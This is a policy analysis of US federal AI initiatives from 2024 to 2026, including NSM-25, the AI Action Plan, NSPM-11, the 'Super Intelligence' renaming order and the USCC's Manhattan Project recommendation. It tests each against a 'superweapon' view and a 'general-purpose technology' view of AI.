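# US government AGI initiatives measured against their rhetoric

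## Superweapon or general-purpose technology: what each view would have a government do

Since 2024, American officials and advisers have compared advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to the Manhattan Project, while the federal government has produced orders, plans and contracts on AI. On 24 November 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), an executive order that put the Energy Department in charge of speeding up science with AI and called for an effort as urgent and ambitious as the Manhattan Project. The order named no budget, as Deni Ellis Béchard pointed out that week in Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*. Federal agencies were absorbing heavy cuts to research grants at the time. Whether the missing budget matters depends on what a government would do if its leaders meant the comparison.

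The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime program in which the United States government built the first atomic bombs. The Congressional Research Service (2009) put its cost at about $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five fiscal years, with annual spending peaking at 0.4 percent of gross domestic product.

### The initiatives in order

Seven initiatives make up most of the record, and they differ in legal weight. Executive orders and presidential memoranda bind federal agencies, within the law and the funding Congress provides. President Joe Biden signed the earliest, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), in October 2024, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) from the U.S.-China Economic and Security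 Review Commission (USCC) is not binding, because the twelve-member commission only advises Congress.

| Date | Initiative | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | NSM-25 | Biden's directions on AI to the national security agencies; Trump rescinded it in June 2026 |
| 19 November 2024 | USCC recommendation | Advice that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | White House strategy for faster innovation, more infrastructure and leadership in AI diplomacy and security |
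| Mid-2025 | Defense Department contracts | Agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, four companies that train the most capable general models |
| 24 November 2025 | Genesis Mission | Executive order for an Energy Department AI platform for science |
| 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11 | Presidential memorandum on faster adoption of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies |
| 29 September 2026 | "Super intelligence" order | Executive order that gives AI a new name in federal documents |

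People use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely, including the USCC commissioners who wanted Congress to race for it. They described systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, then added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a far higher bar. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has used the term more narrowly, for AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above the human level. The plainest definition is AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence usually means the next stage, AI much smarter than people.

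The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". The order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one, according to the full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that the definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. A program that suggests films to watch would seem to qualify. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "super intelligence" in an agency document written after September 2026 how powerful the agency expects AI to become.

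### The superweapon view

The superweapon view is that the first state to obtain advanced AI gains a decisive military advantage over all others. Its best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who self-published a 165-page monograph in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that AGI was plausible by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies could then do AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, which would produce superintelligence. Superintelligence would fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. Even nuclear deterrence would then fail, he argued, because better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would disable them, and robot factories would build missile interceptors by the thousand. He thought a lead of a couple of years would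 bring complete dominance, and that a few months might be enough if AIs sped up AI research quickly enough.

From this he derived, mainly as a forecast, what a government would do. Officials would take charge, the leading AI companies would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would approve trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not expect this to require outright nationalization, and thought the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin could be a model. He conceded that private companies would have a far larger role than they do in nuclear weapons work, where they help make components but may never possess an assembled weapon.

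Secrecy matters in this view because theft would cancel the lead. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected China to steal the key methods or the trained models unless the AI companies secured them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, claiming that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab.

Aschenbrenner admitted that unknown limits of science and many practical frictions could slow everything down, though he thought the advantage would be decisive even without "godlike" advances. Lawfare noted that he was raising money for an investment fund built on the same thesis. That gives him an interest in persuading readers, but it does not refute any step of his argument.

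### The general-purpose technology view

On the general-purpose technology view, AI resembles electricity in that it brings a country power mainly through wide adoption across the economy and the armed forces. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the fullest case for this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues against a common theory that countries rise to dominance by monopolizing innovation in a few leading industries. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, compares that theory to a sprint and Ding's to a marathon, won by the country that works new technology into its whole economy.

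Ding relied on case studies of past industrial revolutions and on statistical analysis, according to the University of Oxford's abstract of his book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He found that American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles, four industries that people credit with making America the world's leading economy, according to Chang Che of the New Yorker, whom Ding's publisher quotes. The country that came out ahead was often not the one that invented the technology. Wellisz's (2024) review, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, opens with a more recent case, the fear in Washington in the 1980s that Japan would overtake the United States through its lead in consumer electronics and semiconductors.

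A government that saw AI as a general-purpose technology would focus on the institutions that spread it. It would train workers, set standards, and get AI into hospitals, factories and army depots. Being first to a new model would matter less. In an interview with The Wire China, Jeffrey Ding argued that political leaders fixate on the wrong things in the AI race, and that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies.

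The two sides disagree most about speed. Ding's cases all concern technologies that people had to learn to use, factory by factory. Aschenbrenner would answer that none of those technologies could do research on itself. If AI can, and if the results turn quickly into weapons, the historical pattern may not hold. If adoption stays slow because organizations change slowly, a lead of a few months gives rivals little to fear. Industrial history cannot settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether AI will follow the same pattern.

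Officials who hold either view may adopt industrial policy, which is government support for chosen industries through subsidies, purchases, permits, trade rules or ownership stakes. They may also adopt it for simpler reasons, such as jobs and exports. For example, Trump's order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, July 2025) sets up a national effort to "support the American AI industry" by promoting its sales abroad. Ding's theory only partly supports such a policy, because helping the companies that make AI does not necessarily help the hospitals and factories that have yet to use it.

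### Five tests

The two views would have a government act differently in five areas. The last column of the table marks actions that would make sense under either view.

| Test | If officials expect a superweapon | If officials expect a general-purpose technology | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much public money | Congress quickly votes very large sums for chips, power and a dedicated program | Moderate sums for research, training and adoption; private investors pay for the models | Research budgets that grow from a small base |
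| Who builds and owns the systems | One effort under state direction, with the government in command of the finished system | Competing companies own their models, and the government is one customer among many | Military purchases of commercial software |
| Compulsion and priority | Suppliers must serve the AI program first; companies merge or take orders | Voluntary agreements and lighter rules | A buyer's right to drop a supplier |
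| How tight the security is | Vetted staff, isolated sites, state secrecy over methods and models | Ordinary commercial security, wide access, some open release | Sharing threat intelligence with companies that want it |
| Sales to rivals | No top chips or models for rivals until the lead is safe | Wide sales, to win customers and set standards | Sales to allies |

The USCC's recommendation illustrates the first and third rows. The commission asked for the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked for a "DX rating" for items in the AI supply chain. DX is the highest priority rating for defense orders, and suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others. The rating costs the Treasury little, but other customers have to wait longer.

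Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in exchange for rules against proliferation, but only once the United States had clearly won. Until then he wanted the largest computing clusters on American soil, and he praised the existing controls on chip exports. General sales of advanced chips to a rival would be very hard to reconcile with the superweapon view. Even an official with Ding's outlook could refuse to sell particular products with direct military uses.

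Military purchases need the most careful interpretation because both views predict them, so they are mostly not evidence for the superweapon view. People who expect AI to spread like other general-purpose technologies want the armed forces to adopt commercial AI, as they want every large organization to. Aschenbrenner, who holds the superweapon view, expected that the government's project might take the form of ordinary defense contracting. The two views differ on the terms of a contract between the Pentagon and an AI company: how much money is actually committed, whether the company may keep selling the same model to everyone else, and who can alter the system or switch it off.

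In NSPM-11, Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries, which is close to Aschenbrenner's vocabulary. He then told the national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers and to form security partnerships with "willing" companies. Those instructions suit the general-purpose view, or at least do not require the superweapon view. He also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of no more than a year, but any large customer can apply that kind of pressure.

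### Why money and compulsion count for more than speeches

Speeches do little to show which view an official holds, because officials with either view could give the same ones. An official who thinks AI will decide the next great war has reason to mention the Manhattan Project, and so does an official who wants attention for a research program. The renaming order is the clearest case of this problem. The only expense Trump provided for in it was the cost of publishing it, which he charged to the White House science office. The Hindustan Times described the order's aim as improving public opinion of AI, and cited a poll in which 73 percent of respondents would oppose a new data center in their community.

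A large appropriation takes votes in Congress and displaces other uses of the money. Forcing a company to hand over a model or merge with a competitor invites lawsuits and may slow the work the government wants done. Officials who think of AI as the next electricity have little reason to accept these drawbacks while private investors are already building the industry. If they instead thought a rival could be months from a weapon the United States could not counter, they would accept the drawbacks and consider them minor.

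Trillions from Congress or a forced merger would be hard to explain unless officials held something like the superweapon view. But their absence could have several explanations, including secrecy, a reluctant Congress and delay. Aschenbrenner himself expected the project to be under way only by late 2026, 2027 or 2028, and he expected the government to be late, as it was with the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale bomb effort began only in December 1941. Small federal budgets for AI in 2025 are therefore weak evidence against the superweapon view. If they stay small through 2028 while the systems keep improving, they will be considerably stronger evidence.

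The government may also have no single view, since officials can disagree and a program can reflect both views. When Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced the Genesis Mission, he invoked the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings. But the goal in the Department of Energy announcement was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which Ding could endorse. Trump, explaining the new name to reporters, ranked super intelligence above the industrial revolution and called it "far bigger than the internet", whereas Aschenbrenner had argued that AGI should be compared to nuclear weapons, not the internet.

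An official can hold both views by expecting AI to behave like electricity for some years and like a weapon afterwards. That official would buy commercial software now and keep the option of compulsion for later. Signs of this approach would include preparations such as secure computing sites, unused legal powers, and staff with the clearances to run a larger program.

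## What presidential documents call AI and what they order

Presidents usually open an order or memorandum with a preamble explaining why they are acting, then assign tasks to named officials, often with a deadline. Agencies have to carry out the tasks but not the preamble, so strong language about AI matters more when a task follows from it. The table separates the preambles from the tasks in the main texts of 2024 to 2026.

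| Document | How the opening describes AI | What agencies must do | Deadlines | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25, 24 October 2024 | An "era-defining technology" that grew up mostly outside government | Test companies' models if the companies agree, guard AI firms against spies, speed up permits, set rules for their own use of AI | About 30 dated tasks, due 30 to 540 days after signing | No sum; depends on what Congress votes |
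| AI Action Plan, 23 July 2025 | A field in which America needs "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance | Over 90 actions that the plan recommends | Near-term, but not binding | A plan cannot commit any |
| NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | Among the "most transformative technologies" in the history of American security | Buy and adapt commercial AI quickly, keep vendors from disabling it, drop companies that resist | Four tasks by 3 September 2026, seven by 3 October | No sum; depends on what Congress votes |
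| Executive Order 14434, 29 September 2026 | "A new era of Super Intelligence" | Use the new name, and draft a new legal definition | One task, due 28 November 2026 | No sum; depends on what Congress votes |

Neither the term AGI nor the Manhattan Project appears in the two national security memoranda or the order of September 2026. No form of the word "superintelligence" appears in the memoranda. Trump made the Manhattan Project comparison in the White House order on the Genesis Mission, which concerns scientific research.

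### NSM-25: companies build, the government tests

Biden signed NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), because his executive order of October 2023 had called for it. It runs to nearly 40 pages, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. In the memorandum, Biden wrote that better algorithms, more efficient chips, growing investment and larger sets of training data were behind recent progress and showed little sign of weakening. Aschenbrenner had predicted AGI from similar reasoning a few months earlier, but Biden drew a much milder conclusion, that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose".

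In the memorandum, Biden several times used "general-purpose" to describe a single model that can do many kinds of task, whereas Ding uses it for a technology that spreads through a whole economy. Biden defined a "frontier AI model" as a general-purpose system near the best performance recorded on public benchmarks. That definition changes as the industry's models improve, and it sets no level of ability, human or otherwise, at which the government would start to treat a model differently. The word "decisive" occurs once and refers to older inventions, namely radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion, but not the atomic bomb.

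Biden expected companies to keep building the most capable systems. He observed that most of the computing power and expertise was in the private sector, and he warned that competitors might soon spend more on research than American developers could match without government support. He asked for easier visas for foreign specialists, an economic assessment of the American AI industry's advantages, and a pilot scheme to give universities and nonprofits access to computing power, rather than the state program that someone with the superweapon view might have proposed. The task closest to building a frontier model was an Energy Department pilot on whether training at that scale could use AI systems and data spread across several sources. In *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, his economic adviser called American leadership in the most advanced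 models vital for national security in the coming years (Brainard, 2024).

The sections on testing come closest to treating AI as a weapon. Biden made the AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department, the main point of contact for AI developers and gave it 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, take harmful actions on its own, or automate the development of other dangerous models. AI that automates AI development is central to Aschenbrenner's forecast, but it takes up only one clause in Biden's list of risks.

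He also ordered classified tests. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, had 120 days to develop rapid tests of how models could aid cyberattacks. The Energy Department, through the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal, had to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks and finish its initial evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it.

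All of this depended on the companies' consent. If testers found a dangerous ability, the institute was to inform the developer and recommend a remedy, but the memorandum gave it no power to block a release. A president who expected one of these companies to produce the next decisive weapon would hardly have let it opt out. The tests also addressed the danger that a model might help someone build existing kinds of weapons, which is narrower than the danger in the superweapon view.

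On espionage, Biden judged that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to obtain American AI advances. He told the intelligence agencies to review their priorities within 90 days and to list, within 180 days, the most plausible ways a foreign power could disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. The committee that screens foreign investment had to consider whether a deal would expose training methods or "critical technical artifacts", which would let an outsider recreate a model cheaply. The most important of these are a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone with a copy of them can run the model. None of these tasks required AI companies to improve their own security. The government would help firms "as necessary", but Biden's orders did not include the vetted staff and isolated sites that Aschenbrenner wanted.

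Energy got much less space. Biden told the White House chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permits and incentives for AI infrastructure and the clean power plants, transmission lines and fiber links that serve it. He set no deadline or capacity target, and he wanted the construction to be consistent with the country's climate goals.

The rules for the agencies' own use of AI were more detailed. Each agency had to have a chief AI officer and a governance board, and to list its "high-impact" uses every year. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger, for example, national security or civil rights. These uses required minimum safeguards, including an assessment of benefits and risks, testing, human oversight and continued monitoring. Some other uses were to be banned. Biden also wanted faster purchasing and gave a working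 group 210 days to recommend changes to the procurement rules.

Biden left office 88 days after he signed NSM-25. By then, only two of its roughly 30 deadlines had passed, one for setting up the procurement working group and one for a coordinating group of the agencies' AI officers. The tests of two frontier models were not due until April 2025, three months into Trump's term. Trump kept the memorandum in force for more than 16 months. It is therefore a good guide to what Biden's staff thought the government's job was, but not to what either president did about AI.

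The memorandum contains no dollar figure, which proves little because its tasks are "subject to the availability of appropriations", a standard clause. A president can tell agencies to request money in the next budget, but Biden did not do so here. He told them to use their existing powers to invest in AI and to consider whether they needed new ones.

### The Action Plan: dominance through deregulation and exports

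On 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan. The Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the passage. The resulting plan, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), opens with a quotation from Trump that would suit either view of AI. He says that breakthroughs in technologies such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power", create new industries and change how people live and work. He does not mention AGI, and neither does the plan's stated objective. In the copy that Chiang posted, that objective is to offer policy recommendations for achieving "global AI dominance".

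Three officials signed the plan's introduction: the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the AI adviser David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then acting as national security adviser. Descriptions of the plan's legal status differ slightly. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, lists it as enacted by the federal government. McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* describes its contents as nonbinding policy goals, and the officials themselves call them "recommendations". AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* notes that the plan is not an executive order and that Trump released it alongside three orders on AI. Those orders contain the binding instructions issued that day.

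Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* lists the plan's three pillars as accelerating innovation, building American AI infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Under the first, agencies are to remove regulations that might slow AI development. Under the second, they are to issue data center permits faster, which Biden also wanted, but without his climate condition. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, read the plan as a program for American supremacy over China. That reading fits the title, *Winning the Race*, but most of the plan's actions are meant to help American companies grow.

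The plan's position on open models, whose weights anyone may download, including rivals, is the hardest part to reconcile with the superweapon view. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio encouraged developers to publish such models, hoping that American ones would become the standard in business and research worldwide, but left the choice to each developer. Officials who expected the next model or two to be decisive would have wanted the weights kept secret, unless they thought that the models worth publishing would always be well behind the secret ones.

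On exports, the plan has the Commerce and State Departments work with industry to supply allies and partners with American AI. An export order Trump signed the same day also aims to have other countries adopt American standards and governance models along with the technology. The order calls AI a "foundational technology" for economic growth and security, and sets the goal of US leadership in "general-purpose and frontier" capabilities. The plan also recommends stricter enforcement of the controls that keep advanced chips from rivals. An official with the superweapon view would endorse stricter enforcement, but so would one who only wanted to keep a commercial and military lead.

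### NSPM-11: a customer that wants control

Trump's memorandum of June 2026 is much shorter than Biden's and mainly concerns the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. The opening describes AI as a way to protect troops, make strikes more precise and keep a technical lead over adversaries. Trump complained that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with bureaucracy and had let agencies depend on single vendors. The text does not use the term "general-purpose". It promises a "decisive" AI advantage, which Trump presented as the result of quicker purchasing, better training and a secure supply chain. In Aschenbrenner's argument, that advantage goes to whoever reaches superintelligence first, and the quality of procurement hardly matters.

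The memorandum has four pillars. Under "adoption", agencies must give national security staff broad access to the best commercial models without delay. Under "adaptation", they adjust commercial or open-source products to their needs, and may develop AI themselves where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. "Accountability" forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and keeps commanders responsible for obeying those limits.

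The remaining pillar, "assurance", contains the most unusual rule. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has the capability to disable or degrade an AI system on which the mission depends, or to prevent its use. They must also ensure that none can make material changes to the system without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that runs a model on its own servers can normally cut off access, tighten the model's refusals or replace it with a new version overnight. A contract can forbid these acts, but the company would still have the capability, which is the word Trump used. To comply fully, an agency would probably need to run its own copy of the model on computers that it controls.

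The rule affects who commands the finished system, one of the points on which the two views of AI differ. It gives the government command of the copy it uses, but the company still owns the model, sells it to others and decides what to build next. The rule is compatible with the general-purpose view, since any military would want similar assurance about the software in its ships and aircraft. But it shows that Trump's advisers thought dependence on a few AI companies was a real danger.

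The penalty for repeatedly defying the memorandum's policies is the loss of contracts, and it also applies to subcontractors. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) lists the inclusion of subcontractors among its main warnings to clients. Trump did not define the "pattern of conduct" that triggers the penalty, so agency heads have wide discretion. They must report any waiver to the White House in writing within 30 days.

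The dated tasks are mostly administrative. By 3 September 2026 the defense secretary, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, had to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Other officials had to produce a policy on AI in national security systems by the same day. By 3 October agencies had to revise their purchasing procedures, design a training curriculum and start a reserve of outside AI experts. The Energy Department received an open-ended instruction to develop AI for national security missions through the Genesis Mission.

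One task looks like preparation for a possible government frontier AI program. Trump gave White House officials, working with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, 90 days to draw up a roadmap for computing resources, including high-security advanced AI facilities and a test range for national security uses. A government that wanted to keep the option of running its own frontier program would need such sites, but it would also need them to run commercial models on classified data. Trump made everything beyond the roadmap depend on money from Congress.

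NSPM-11 revoked NSM-25 along with the guidance that agencies had issued under it. Trump kept some of Biden's subjects and dropped others.

| Subject | NSM-25 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Voluntary tests of companies' models before release, and classified tests for weapons risks | Standard methods for testing the AI that national security agencies use |
| Theft of models | Intelligence review, study of the supply chain, screening of foreign investment | Partnerships with willing companies, including staff vetting, joint exercises and help with data center security |
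| Computing | Agencies consider AI when they build facilities; faster permits | Roadmap for secure government facilities |
| Specialists | Easier visas for foreigners | Special hiring powers and a reserve of outside experts; nothing on visas |
| Agencies' own use | Banned uses, safeguards for high-impact uses, yearly lists | Broad principles, with a detailed policy to follow |
| Other countries | A strategy for international norms | Intelligence on foreign AI, and a strategy for sharing the findings with allies |

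Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The civil liberties group EPIC objected more strongly in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights. Both judgments fit the published text, but the contrast between the two presidents is less sharp than they suggest. Biden also wanted simpler purchasing and warned that the country would lose ground if it did not act quickly. Trump left the detailed rules on AI use to the policy due in September, so their absence from the memorandum does not mean that he abolished them all. Fudan University pointed out that some testing of companies' models moved to the voluntary cyber assessments in an order Trump had signed three days earlier.

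Protection for AI companies grew stronger, at least on paper. NSPM-11 names a newer danger, "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on large numbers of answers from another company's model. Agencies are to offer AI companies technical support like that given to defense contractors. Accepting the support is voluntary, as it was under Biden, and neither president required AI companies to meet a security standard before training a powerful model.

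### The order that made every AI "super"

Trump's renaming order of September 2026 is the only one of the four texts that mentions superintelligence. Trump argued in its purpose section, which the Hindustan Times printed in full, that today's systems far exceed what scientists imagined when they coined the term "artificial intelligence", and that "Super Intelligence" describes them better. The operative sections, which do not depend on this argument, require agencies to use the new name in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to change older regulations, contracts or grants. Because the new name keeps the old legal definition, it covers a program that predicts which trucks will need repairs as well as a frontier model that writes software for hours without help.

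Arnold & Porter told companies in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes very little for now. It changes no statute, imposes no duty on private parties and carries no penalty. Its one task with a deadline could matter more. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities Trump had described, and to say whether it should replace the existing one. Only Congress can adopt such a definition, and the order does not require the White House to publish the proposal. If Congress narrowed the definition to the most capable systems, the term would become useful evidence again.

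Trump has tried to spread the name beyond the executive branch. On 28 November, the day the proposal was due, he wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the name mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*.

The order makes it harder to judge what officials believe from the words they use. If the two national security memoranda are typical, superintelligence was rare in presidential directives before 29 September 2026, so an official who used the word then was making a choice. Since then, officials have used it because they must, so counts of the word from before and after the order are not comparable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, was soon updating its communications, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, which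 reproduces a law firm's advice to federal contractors. The firm suggested that contractors ask agencies whether a requirement had changed or only its wording.

The order leaves historical documents unchanged, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued the same evening, appears to apply the new name to older policies. According to long quotations in 1news.az's *Белый дом*, a Russian-language news report, the fact sheet describes Biden's AI rules as rules on "SI" and the 2025 Action Plan as a program for winning the "SI race", although the plan's title still says AI. Someone who read only the fact sheet could conclude that the United States had pursued a superintelligence policy for years.

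Federal writers have also lost a plain term for AI much smarter than people. An Energy Department analyst who wants to warn that such AI may be five years away has to invent a description, because "Super Intelligence" now officially includes the truck-repair program. In documents written after September 2026, a reader learns more from the abilities described, the deadlines set and the systems covered than from the name used for the technology.

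### Secret annexes and orders that nobody can enforce

Both national security memoranda have classified annexes. Biden's covers, among other things, how to counter adversaries' use of AI, and Trump's was due within 90 days. A president who had decided to build a superweapon might well put the decision in an annex, so the public text shows only the minimum the government has ordered. This is the best reason for caution in interpreting the mild tasks described above. But a secret program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would today need so many chips and so much electricity that suppliers and power companies would probably notice, even if they did not know its purpose.

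A deadline in a published order shows that a president gave an instruction, not that anyone followed it. Each of the three signed texts ends with a clause stating that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. If an agency misses a date, the president can complain or dismiss someone, but a company or citizen cannot sue to make the agency comply. The next president can also cancel the text, as Trump did with NSM-25 after 19 months. Officials planning a multiyear effort would want a statute and funding behind it.

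The documents reliably show how each administration divided the work between the state and the companies. Biden and Trump disagreed about regulation, foreign specialists and international rules, but they divided the work in much the same way. Companies build the frontier models, the government buys and adapts them, and cooperation on security is voluntary. Because the two presidents wanted such different things from AI, their agreement on this point is better evidence of policy than the adjectives in either text. Neither president used his public memorandum to order a company to build, hand over or stop anything, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that underlies the DX rating.

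## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AGI and Congress's response

On 19 November 2024, less than four weeks after Biden signed NSM-25, the USCC urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Neither Biden nor Trump ordered such a program. Members of Congress who expected AI to become a superweapon could now support a proposal from an advisory body that Congress had created.

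### The text of the recommendation

Commissioner Michael Kuiken says in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress set up the commission in 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization, to watch both China and the executive branch. Much of its work concerns trade, Taiwan and the Chinese military. In 2024 it heard 59 expert witnesses at six hearings, one of them on emerging technologies. That hearing contributed to USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the annual report that covers AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries.

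All 12 commissioners approved the report. They marked ten of its 32 recommendations as especially important and listed the AGI program first. They voted on the report as a whole, so the vote does not show how strongly each of them wanted the AGI program.

The commissioners asked Congress for multiyear contracting authority with funding attached and a DX rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". They did not specify an amount of money, a deadline or an agency to run the program.

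Multiyear authority matters because Congress approves most federal money a year at a time, and agencies generally may not promise money that Congress has not approved. A company deciding whether to build a data center for the government would want a longer commitment. But the authority is only useful if Congress also provides the money, and the commissioners' request gave no figure, so it could have meant a few hundred million dollars or the trillions that Aschenbrenner expected.

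The second half of the commissioners' definition of AGI is much more demanding than the first, which also causes a practical problem. A contracting officer needs a test for whether a supplier has delivered, and the commissioners did not say which half counted. The program might meet the first half years before it met the second.

### How a DX rating works

The DX rating is the higher of two priority ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of Commerce Department regulations under the Defense Production Act. A supplier must schedule DO-rated orders ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and DX-rated orders ahead of both. With limited exceptions, it may not refuse a rated order. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a DX rating on an order for a generator also gives top priority to orders for the generator's parts.

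The rating provides no funding, and the government still pays the supplier's normal price. The trade publication MeriTalk nevertheless described the rating as a way to give AI programs "top funding and resources".

The Pentagon uses DO ratings routinely but reserves DX for a few programs, each approved by the secretary or deputy secretary of defense. In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates approved a DX rating for the armored trucks that protected troops in Iraq from roadside bombs. The Navy's Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles, also have one. Few programs can hold the rating because DX orders don't outrank one another, so if every program had it, suppliers would fill orders in the same sequence as before.

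That makes the commissioners' wording odd. Trucks and submarines are specific products, whereas an "ecosystem" could include chips, servers, transformers, cooling equipment and perhaps power plants, for every AI company in the country. Rating all of it would push hospitals and car factories back in the queue without deciding which AI company came first. The rating also has no legal force over suppliers abroad, and factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, so it would probably speed up US-made electrical equipment more than chips.

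### Contracts with private companies

In an interview with Axios in early 2025, Kuiken said the program "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commissioners had mostly left the details to the executive branch. He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also been run through contracts with industry.

He was right about the contracts. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, and other companies ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. But the government paid for and owned the plants, an Army general directed the work, and no company could sell a bomb to anyone else. An agreement to buy access to a model that its maker also sells to banks would also be a contract with industry, but would have little in common with Hanford.

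The recommendation fits either arrangement, since "acquiring" a capability could mean buying it as a customer or controlling it as a state. The commissioners did not say who would own the finished system, whether its maker could sell it commercially, or who could switch it off. They attached no security measures to the program. The closest they came was a separate proposal to stop China-based investors from taking board seats or receiving inside information at American companies in strategic technologies. Aschenbrenner had forecast money, priority, isolated sites and vetted staff, but the commissioners asked only for the money and priority.

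Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, made the idea sound milder still. According to ThePrint, he suggested that faster permits for data centers might show how a public-private partnership could accelerate AI development. Biden had told his staff to work on faster permits a month earlier, and Trump's Action Plan later promised them. ThePrint also reported that OpenAI, an obvious candidate for the contracts, had called for more government funding for AI. This doesn't show that the commissioners were insincere, but it does show that a "Manhattan Project" could in practice consist largely of industrial policy.

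### Was China racing?

On the day the report came out, Helberg told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes about AI, objected that nothing in the report supported this. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in nearly 800 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States join the race.

The main findings of the technology chapter support him. The USCC commissioners wrote that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, that it and like-minded countries had the advantage in advanced chips, and that China was having "mixed success" in AI competition. They described Chinese work on autonomous vehicles, military decision-making and "cognitive warfare", and noted many government-led and "ostensibly private" efforts to build advanced models. They did not say any of these efforts aimed at AGI.

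Helberg gave an opening statement at the February 2024 hearing behind the chapter, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). A witness from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, testified mainly about investment trends in Chinese AI and the institutions behind its commercial development, but also covered the obstacles, including American limits on investment. This testimony is evidence of a strong commercial rival, whereas a secret or state-run sprint to AGI would involve, for example, the government concentrating chips and researchers in a few places.

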